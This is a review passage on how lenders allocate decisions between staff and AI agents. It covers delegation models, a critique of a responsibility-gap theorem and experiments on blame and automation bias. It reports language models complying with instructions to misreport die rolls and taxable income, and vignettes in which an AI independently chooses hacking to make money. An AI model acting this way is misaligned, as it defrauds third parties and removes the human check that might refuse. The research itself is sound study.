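Douer and Meyer take the reviewer's ability as given, but in practice an officer can choose whether to read the accounts. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt an economic model of authority inside firms to study how an AI system affects that choice.

Suppose the lender can handle an application in several ways, with different loan sizes and terms. The lender's best option is worth B to the lender and βb to the officer. The officer's favourite, perhaps because it brings a bonus, is worth b to the officer and αB to the lender. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the two sides' interests agree more closely. Doing nothing is worth zero, and another option would be disastrous for both, so neither wants to pick at random.

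The AI's capability, E, is the probability that it finds out which option is which. The officer finds out with probability e, which depends on the officer's effort and has a cost g(e) that rises more and more steeply as e increases.

If the officer has the final say, an officer who has investigated successfully picks the officer's favourite. Otherwise the officer accepts the AI's recommendation, if it has one. The expected payoffs are:

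- Lender: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has the final say, the officer's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing:

- Lender: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

A little more effort is worth (1 − Eβ)b to an officer with authority and (1 − E)b to one without. Both amounts shrink as E rises, so a more capable AI weakens the incentive to investigate, because the officer can rely on it more often for an acceptable answer. The incentive is weaker still without authority, because the officer's work is wasted whenever the AI succeeds.

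To see what this costs the lender, take B = b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, with an effort cost of e²/2, a form that Athey and colleagues also use. The payoffs then give these results:

| AI's capability (E) | Officer decides: effort | Officer decides: lender's payoff | AI decides: officer's effort | AI decides: lender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
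| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The lender does better to leave authority with the officer until E reaches 0.875, even though the AI already finds the right option more often than the officer does at E = 0.8. The case for the officer is strongest when the officer's interests are close to the lender's, the AI is mediocre and having authority makes a large difference to the officer's effort. Once E is at least as large as α, the AI should always decide. Athey and colleagues' shortcut, that the AI should decide whenever αβ is at most 1, can't be right, because αβ never exceeds 1 and the AI would therefore always decide.

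A mediocre AI also leaves this lender worse off than no AI at all. The example exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that an officer without AI investigates until certain, which few real officers would do. But Athey and colleagues show that the effect can occur whenever effort falls quickly enough as the AI improves. An organisation might then choose a less reliable system, or an "antagonistic" one whose recommendations the officer dislikes enough to investigate for themselves. Miller (2020), an article for Stanford's business school, gives a hiring example in which a biased manager who dislikes an unbiased system's shortlist may read every application in order to argue against it. Athey points out in the article that this doesn't reduce the bias if the manager still makes the decision.

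These payoffs leave out the applicant's losses. A lender that followed the model might keep its agent unreliable for profit, even if the extra mistakes hurt sound firms. In the model, human authority is useful only because it motivates people to gather information, so the model gives no reason to keep a person in charge of a decision that a perfect AI could make, though Shabad and Goetze would still want someone who could give reasons.

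### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim a much stronger result. They consider schemes that give each person and each AI agent a share of the responsibility for every type of outcome, and they set four conditions, or axioms, for an acceptable scheme:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affect the chance of an outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
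- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They prove that no scheme can meet all four when the AI agents are autonomous enough and influence runs in a loop that includes both people and agents.

Tibebu and Shemtaga describe an agent's autonomy with four numbers, but their theorem uses only two. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known, which is Douer and Meyer's ratio with the person and the machine swapped. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among AI agents in such loops, and |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest loop. The threshold, which they call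 the Accountability Horizon, is 1 − 1/|C_min|.

Suppose one of the lender's agents gathers evidence, another proposes a decision, and an officer sends comments back to the first agent before the decision is final. The loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the first agent has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, its compound autonomy is 0.72. If the second agent scores 0.95 and 0.9, its compound autonomy is about 0.86. Λ is the lower figure, 0.72, which is above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of a trading firm, with ten staff and eight trading agents, falls just below the threshold at 0.62.

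The proof has three steps:

1. Pick an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop affect. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share.
2. A lemma states that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from them. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ either.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires 1, which is impossible when Λ is above the threshold.

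In the lending case, each of the three members can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, or 84% in total, which leaves 16% with nobody.

The arithmetic is sound, but the lemma in step 2 is false for decisions with two outcomes. When Λ is 0.72, the lemma implies that the officer can assign a probability of at most 0.28 to refusal and at most 0.28 to approval, but the two must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises whenever Λ is above 0.5, and the threshold is never below 0.5, so the theorem establishes nothing about a choice between lending and refusing. The mistake is to infer that the officer can't predict the outcome because the officer lacks information about the agent. If the agent refused 95% of applications, the officer could predict a refusal without understanding the agent's reasoning.

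The argument might work for outcomes defined so narrowly that each has a low probability, such as a refusal for one particular reason. But then the amount of missing responsibility would depend on how narrowly somebody chose to define them. Matthias's lift example has the same problem, because the maker couldn't foresee one particular delay but could foresee delays in general. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 invented groups of people and agents, but they calculated the missing share from the theorem's own formula, so the simulations couldn't have exposed a fault in the lemma.

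Even if the lemma held, the theorem would not cover the original refused loan, in which the agent refuses and sends the letter without anyone reviewing the decision. Influence runs only one way in that case, and Tibebu and Shemtaga regard such arrangements as governable at any level of autonomy. Adding an officer whose comments go back to the agent could push the lender over the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also let software bear a share of the responsibility. If only people can be responsible, as most philosophers think, then under these axioms a single officer in the loop could not bear all of the responsibility unless Λ were zero.

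### Which axiom to give up

Dropping Non-Vacuity would not resolve the contradiction, which doesn't depend on it. Relaxing Completeness would mean accepting that some responsibility belongs to nobody. The careful lender, for example, might have to accept that no one was to blame for the mix-up of names. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a threshold would still remain, but it would rise to 1 − γ/|C_min| if the shares need only add up to γ. A more radical change would be to stop dividing responsibility into shares. On Kiener's view, for example, two people can each be answerable for the whole of a harm.

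The Foreseeability Bound seems the easiest axiom for a business to give up. It caps a person's responsibility for an outcome at their estimate of its probability, but ordinary blame can exceed that. A manager who knowingly took a 10% risk of ruining a customer may be entirely to blame if the customer is ruined, yet the axiom would cap the manager's responsibility at 10%.

The theorem rules out only schemes that meet every axiom, so liability that does not depend on a causal share escapes it. Strict liability can drop the need for foresight, and vicarious liability makes an employer answer for what an employee did. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the option of naming one human overseer, which violates both Attributability and the Foreseeability Bound. A rule that the lender pays for its agents' mistakes would work the same way, although, as Nissenbaum warned, compensation does not guarantee an explanation.

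The lender may not need this escape, because it built the loop and could shut it down, which gives it a causal share in any ordinary sense. The model leaves this share out because it treats the arrangement of people and agents as fixed and counts only actions within it. It therefore excludes the decision to deploy, where many critics of the responsibility gap locate human responsibility.

### Someone who could have decided either way

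Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach a more useful result without dividing responsibility into shares. They count a participant as responsible for an outcome if that participant could at some point have guaranteed the opposite outcome, whatever the others did. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see all earlier moves, they prove that every outcome has a responsible participant exactly when the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that it always reaches a point at which one participant can force either outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that only an elected dictatorship can prevent responsibility from spreading across several participants.

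The theorem matters for how a lender arranges approvals. Suppose a loan goes ahead only if the agent and the officer both approve it, each without seeing the other's vote. If the loan is refused, nobody is responsible in this sense, because neither could have guaranteed the loan alone. This holds even if the officer cast the only vote against, which suggests that the definition is too narrow. If the officer instead sees the agent's recommendation first and can then approve or refuse the loan, the officer is responsible for either outcome.

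The power to prevent an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it if they lack the information to use that power. Naumov and Tao give the example of someone who draws the wrong straw and could have avoided it by picking the other, but had no way of knowing which was which. They therefore also require that a responsible participant know how to bring about the other outcome. An officer who can overrule any refusal but has no time to open the file is in a similar position.

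Their participants can also be artificial. An agent that refuses loans with no one able to intervene is a dictator in their sense, so the procedure has no formal gap, even though the agent can't answer to the firm. A lender that wants to use the theorem has to add its own requirement that the participant with the final say be a person.

### What the proofs take for granted

The most secure of these results is that a sensible reviewer contributes less as the machine gets better. However, Douer and Meyer's proof assumes that the reviewer knows how accurate the machine is and has evidence independent of it. An officer who reads only the agent's summary of a file has no such evidence. The calculation also assumes that behaviour is stable over time, so it fails for a reviewer whose attention declines through the day. Athey and colleagues prove that taking authority away reduces effort, but they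 assume that an AI makes no recommendation when it hasn't found the answer. The agent that confused two companies made a confident recommendation, and an officer's check is worth more against such mistakes than it is in their basic model.

None of the models includes a forum that can demand reasons, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires. They concern influence over an outcome, which can exist without accountability, and vice versa. An officer who agrees with the agent every time scores zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, yet might be able to use the accounts to justify each refusal to the firm's owner.

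## Experiments on people who delegate and people who assign blame

A manager might let an AI agent refuse loans because it is cheaper than a loan officer, or because turning people down is unpleasant. Economists studied the second motive before businesses had AI agents, by paying people to make decisions either themselves or through somebody else.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and often close to nothing. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) attributes this to the person who hires the agent feeling less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

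In their own experiment, Bartling and Fischbacher let those affected by a decision respond to it. Groups of four divided 20 points. The first player could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unequal one that gave nine points each to the first and second players and one point each to two recipients. The first player could also pass the choice to the second, who then had to decide. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

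When the first player chose the unequal split directly, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from that player. When the first player delegated and the second player chose the unequal split, recipients took 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have anticipated this, because 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. Over ten rounds, recipients did not start punishing delegators more, and first players delegated increasingly often.

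Delegation shifted blame without making the results less fair, at least when recipients could punish. In that case, about 61% of groups ended with the equal split if the first player could delegate, compared with 63% if not. Without punishment, the unequal split was more common with delegation (80%) than without it (65%). This fits Hamman and colleagues' finding, although each figure comes from only about 35 groups.

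In one version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unequal split. This is closer to delegating to software, because a die can't lose points. Recipients took 2.98 points from the first player when the die produced the unequal split, compared with 4.64 when the first player chose it directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the first player's punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person reduced it by more than two-thirds. An AI agent can't be penalised either, but it appears to make a choice, so it might deflect more blame than a die.

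A delegate can take blame even without any power to help. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013), the delegate could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients still gave a milder punishment to someone who delegated than to someone who made the selfish choice in person, and they punished the delegate more than when the delegate had no choice. A loan officer who can choose the wording of a refusal but can't approve the loan is in much the same position, which is close to a moral crumple zone.

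However, merely having someone else announce a decision can backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily. The researchers attributed this to how spokespeople delivered the news.

### Four ways of instructing a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

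Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine and told it what to do in one of four ways:

| Method | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reporting every roll accurately | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each of the six numbers | Rules that always matched the roll | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of example data to train the machine | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
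| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |
| Writing instructions in plain language | Wanting every roll reported accurately | About 75% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get there, without having to spell out the lie in a rule that turns every two into a six. This doesn't explain why honesty fell by 20 points even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

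The figures for rules, training data and the dial come from two studies, with 597 and 801 participants. In the second, people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever method they had, so they were evidently no more likely to delegate when the method made cheating easier to deny. Those who delegated cheated about as much as people who had no choice about delegating.

The 15% figure needs some care because any setting short of the accuracy end counted as cheating, even if a participant left the dial in the middle to hedge. But the main result also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers and when they changed the labels on the dial.

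The result is harder to apply to business because, in the experiment, the machine could increase profit only by misreporting. A lender that tells its agent to maximise profit may just want it to price loans better. The dial best matches the case of a manager who suspects that an agent can't meet its target without breaking a rule, and who prefers not to find out. That manager has an excuse if the agent is caught, and the experiment suggests that many people will use such an excuse when a system makes one available.

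### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

In the plain-language study, 390 participants each wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating, but the outcomes differed after that.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. People still complied with only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, across this study and a later one on tax. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and machines received those meant for people, so the wording doesn't explain it.

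This points to a problem with delegation that has little to do with responsibility gaps. A manager who wants to reject valid refund claims normally needs employees to do it, and any of them might refuse or report it. With a compliant AI agent, the manager may not need anyone's cooperation. The manager is just as much to blame, but fewer people can stop the scheme or expose it. But as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge, instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation with an employee.

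The researchers also tested three messages meant to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. The other three models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions.

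Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging because someone has to write a separate ban for each kind of misconduct, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. A company could automatically add bans to its employees' prompts, but only for misconduct it had anticipated.

The tax study used a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. This time, the 695 people whose instructions the researchers analysed asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted a chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant, and Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would matter a great deal to a tax authority. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare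 nothing, less than in the die task but still more than people did.

Businesses often choose an agent by its results instead of writing its instructions. In a supplementary study, participants chose agents after seeing how they had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A lender that compares AI products only by profit could also choose a dishonest one without anyone asking how it earns that profit.

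The four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have since replaced them several times, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. Even then, newer models weren't reliably easier to restrain, since the oldest of the four was the easiest. The findings about rules, training data and the dial should stay valid for longer, because the machines in those studies were simple programs and the dishonesty came from the people instructing them.

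### When delegation made people more cooperative

Delegating to a machine can also improve behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played a game that resembles collective problems such as climate change. Each player began with 40 units of money and paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. Paying 2 units every round was a fair share, but everyone had a reason to pay less and hope others would make up the difference.

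Of the 12 groups in which people played for themselves, 8 reached the target. When players chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they programmed an agent themselves, 7 of 8 did. Groups that mixed people with agents did about as well as people alone, with 11 of 16 succeeding. The samples are small, and if two more all-human groups had succeeded, most of the difference between them and the groups that used only agents would have disappeared.

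Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents worked as a commitment device. Once the game began, players couldn't give in to the temptation to hold back, or retaliate when others seemed to be contributing too little. They also describe work by de Melo and colleagues, who found that people acted more fairly through machines than in person. De Melo's participants were just as fair when they merely wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation. This suggests that the machine mattered mainly because it forced people to plan ahead.

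The results are compatible with those of Köbis and colleagues because the incentives differed. Cheating always paid in the die task, whereas a player who contributed nothing in the collective game risked losing everything along with the rest of the group. Players in the collective game also chose or programmed specific behaviour, such as always paying 2 units, which is closer to writing explicit rules than to turning a dial towards profit.

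A shop might benefit in the same way if it set its refund agent to honour every valid claim before a bad quarter tempted a manager to be stricter. But this works only if the shop states the rule explicitly and the manager can't easily change it.

### Blame in a team of one person and one AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people assign blame when a team makes a mistake. In the study, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal audit found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't show which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

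In all four studies, they gave the person a larger share when the other member was an AI:

| Scenario | Person's share, paired with a person | Person's share, paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending; participant is on the team | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information; participant is an observer | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Filing error; participant is an observer | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that customers couldn't afford; participant is on the team | 48.5 | 58.9 |
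| Discriminatory lending; participant is an observer | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discriminatory lending; participant is on the team | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The differences range from 7 to about 13 points. (The paper's summary gives the largest as 14, but the averages it reports differ by 13.) As Nyilasy and colleagues stress, people took on more responsibility even when it meant blaming themselves, but in the first study they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. They put even more on a human colleague, so the result could equally mean that people are more willing to blame a colleague than a machine.

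Opinions also varied more when the team included an AI. In the case of the falsified information, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 22.7 points for mixed teams and 10.8 for all-human ones. Some participants evidently assigned most of the responsibility to the person in a mixed team and others did not, a disagreement that the average doesn't show. For two people, an even split is the obvious answer when participants have no other information.

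Nyilasy and colleagues believe that people hold an AI's human partner more responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the second study, participants rated the person as much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But they gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the answer they had just given. Two other explanations had less support. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they assigned responsibility. Feeling threatened by the AI didn't explain why they blamed themselves either.

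### Punishing people who followed AI advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Before choosing, some read advice from either a person or GPT-4 that recommended one of the options. Another 633 people then judged such choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

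The judges spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving any advice. They spent 4.35 points when the person had followed a human's advice to be selfish and 4.33 when that advice came from an AI. Bad advice therefore partly excused the person, whether it came from a human or an AI.

The excuse reduced punishment by about a fifth, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's players avoided two-thirds of it by handing over the decision itself. The experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast makes sense because someone who takes advice still makes the choice. A loan officer who follows an agent's recommendation could expect to still get most of the blame for wrongly refusing a loan.

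Judges spent more on punishing selfish people if those people had rejected advice to be generous. They even spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had rejected a human's advice to be selfish. If colleagues react the same way, an officer who overrules a recommendation that turns out to be right would fare worse than one who never received any.

When Leib and colleagues asked the judges to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, the source of the advice mattered a little. For selfish choices that followed advice, judges gave a human adviser 38 points out of 100 and an AI adviser 36. The direction matches Nyilasy and colleagues' result, since the human decision-maker bore slightly more responsibility when the adviser was an AI. Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small for judges to pay to act on it. The two questions also differed,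 because judges could assign responsibility to the adviser but could take money only from the decision-maker.

### Who chose the harmful step

Neither of these experiments involved an AI that clearly chose to do something nobody had asked for. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such cases with stories in which someone gives an instruction and bank accounts get hacked. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

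| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money; it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the person to make money; the person chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

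When only one party chose to hack, participants blamed that party more, whether it was a person or an AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. They also blamed a person who chose to hack more than an AI that made the same choice. Giving the AI its own aim as well as its own methods made almost no difference, so blame seems to depend on whether the AI chose the harmful step.

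For a business, the important change is that the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the instruction left out the method. Much of this drop is fair, since the user in the second story asked for nothing illegal. But it also shows why a vague instruction might appeal to someone who does want the illegal result. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine, and observers in this study blamed users less when they did so.

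Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as an important cause, whether it had ignored worrying security test results or failed to run the tests. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they blamed the user less, even though in one version the user had also left the system unsupervised. People who blame an AI are therefore still willing to blame the company behind it, which counts against the idea that a machine's choice makes everyone else seem innocent.

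Describing the AI as two components had a similar effect. When a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose the method, even though the user had done nothing different. This comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment because the participants came from separate studies. The result resembles the problem of many hands. A lender that describes its agent as a chain of products from different suppliers might attract less blame than one that describes the same system as a single agent.

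### Why the findings differ

The results probably differ mostly because participants knew different amounts about what had happened. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants couldn't tell who had made the mistake, and many assumed that the person was in charge. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew who had chosen to hack. Leib and colleagues' judges knew that the decision-maker had made the selfish choice, so they had little reason to care who had written the advice.

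On this reading, the findings support one another. Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human partner because the AI seems less free to choose, and Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI more when it visibly chooses. An employee might therefore receive less blame when paired with an agent that plans its own work than with a system that scores applications. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest the effect could reverse if people saw the AI as having broad authority, but they did not test this.

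Whether people are judging themselves or someone else matters less. In the study that compared the two directly, participants gave themselves about nine points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo. Replacing the human colleague with an AI raised the person's share of responsibility by a similar amount whether participants were judging themselves or Jo.

The AI's role is a likelier explanation than real money for why Leib and colleagues found so little difference between human and AI advice. An adviser's influence ends when someone else decides, whereas a teammate shares the work. Real money doesn't fully explain the result, because their unpaid question about responsibility also produced a gap of only two points, compared with at least seven in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies. Findings also vary with the setting in other research described by Carro and Lagnado. People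 tended to blame self-driving cars more than the humans involved, but in a study set in agriculture they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision.

Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to respond to scenarios about an imaginary bank. No participant could lose a job or had to discipline a colleague whose account of events might have changed their mind. Staff who have to defend a machine's decisions to angry customers may be less willing to accept responsibility than someone answering an online survey. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to their analysis beforehand, although the effect appeared in all four.

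Participants had to divide all the responsibility between the employee and the other team member. They couldn't assign any to the bank, the developer or the manager who had put the team together, all of whom could matter in a real dispute. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed a developer when the story included one. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants might therefore have given the employee's extra points to the bank if the scale had allowed it.

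## Experiments on whether human review catches errors

In Nyilasy and colleagues' studies, people put more of the blame for a bank's mistake on an employee whose teammate was an AI. That would be fairer if employees could usually catch an AI's mistakes. Companies that keep a human in the loop (someone who must approve an automated decision or can stop it) often assume employees can do this. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s, first with students and pilots using simple warning systems, then with recruiters and bankers using AI advice, and recently with people supervising AI agents.

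### Automation bias and the loss of skill

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid made mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

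Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them. Skitka calls the first an omission error and the second a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when it is wrong. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%.

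The aid still raised their overall accuracy from about 84% to about 89%. A person with automated help can therefore do better on average but be bad at catching the machine's errors, which is what a lender wants its loan officer to do.

Anchoring may make this worse. People who see an answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, so an officer who opens a file marked "refuse" may read the accounts looking for reasons to refuse.

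In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly, which she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to step in when something goes wrong. But people learn how to step in by doing the routine work, so supervisors get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. An officer who has spent three years approving an agent's decisions may no longer recognise a sound firm with unusual accounts.

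One possible remedy is to make reviewers answer for the result. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. The pilots' results suggest that naming an accountable reviewer at a company may not change how closely that person checks the work.

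### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people investigate less as their AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international skills survey that included their maths scores, so Dell'Acqua could check whether the recruiters had chosen well. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was 100%, about 85% or about 75% accurate, and they knew how accurate it was.

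Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. They also judged applications more accurately than recruiters with better AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model shows how this could happen. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and investigating always reveals the right answer but reduces that value by 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85 on average and investigating is worth 0.9, so the recruiter investigates and never makes a mistake. If the AI is right 95% of the time, following it is worth 0.95, so the recruiter stops investigating and gets 5% of the decisions wrong.

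The model assumes that people find the right answer when they try, but the recruiters often didn't. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI, and 74% with the AI that was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the more accurate AI must have departed from its advice in at least a tenth of cases, more often for the worse than for the better. Collins concludes that the firm should have taken recruiters out of this task instead of trying to keep them alert.

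Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It was only about one percentage point, and the instructions both praised the better AI more warmly and gave a higher figure for its accuracy, so either the praise or the figure could have affected the recruiters. The evidence that better AI reduces effort is more convincing than the evidence that it leads to worse decisions.

### Reviewing discriminatory advice

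A lender may also rely on its officers to stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this kind of oversight for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did sums against the clock, to represent their productivity as employees, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, earning more if the applicants they chose had performed well. Some professionals had no AI, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.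 The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when working without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

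Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Their choices therefore probably favoured men less than the generic AI would have alone. But the professionals seem to have discounted all of its advice instead of identifying the discriminatory part. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

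The experiment paid people for choosing good performers rather than for being fair, which is a realistic incentive. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A lender that expects its officers to stop discrimination would have to tell them so and accept that this might sometimes cost it money.

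### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. In a bird identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest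 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

On this evidence, an officer who is better than the agent at assessing small firms should improve its decisions, and one who is worse will probably make some of them worse. Lenders have most reason to delegate when the agent is better than the officer. Humans and AI together also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as approving a loan does. They did slightly better on creating content, but that gain could have been due to chance.

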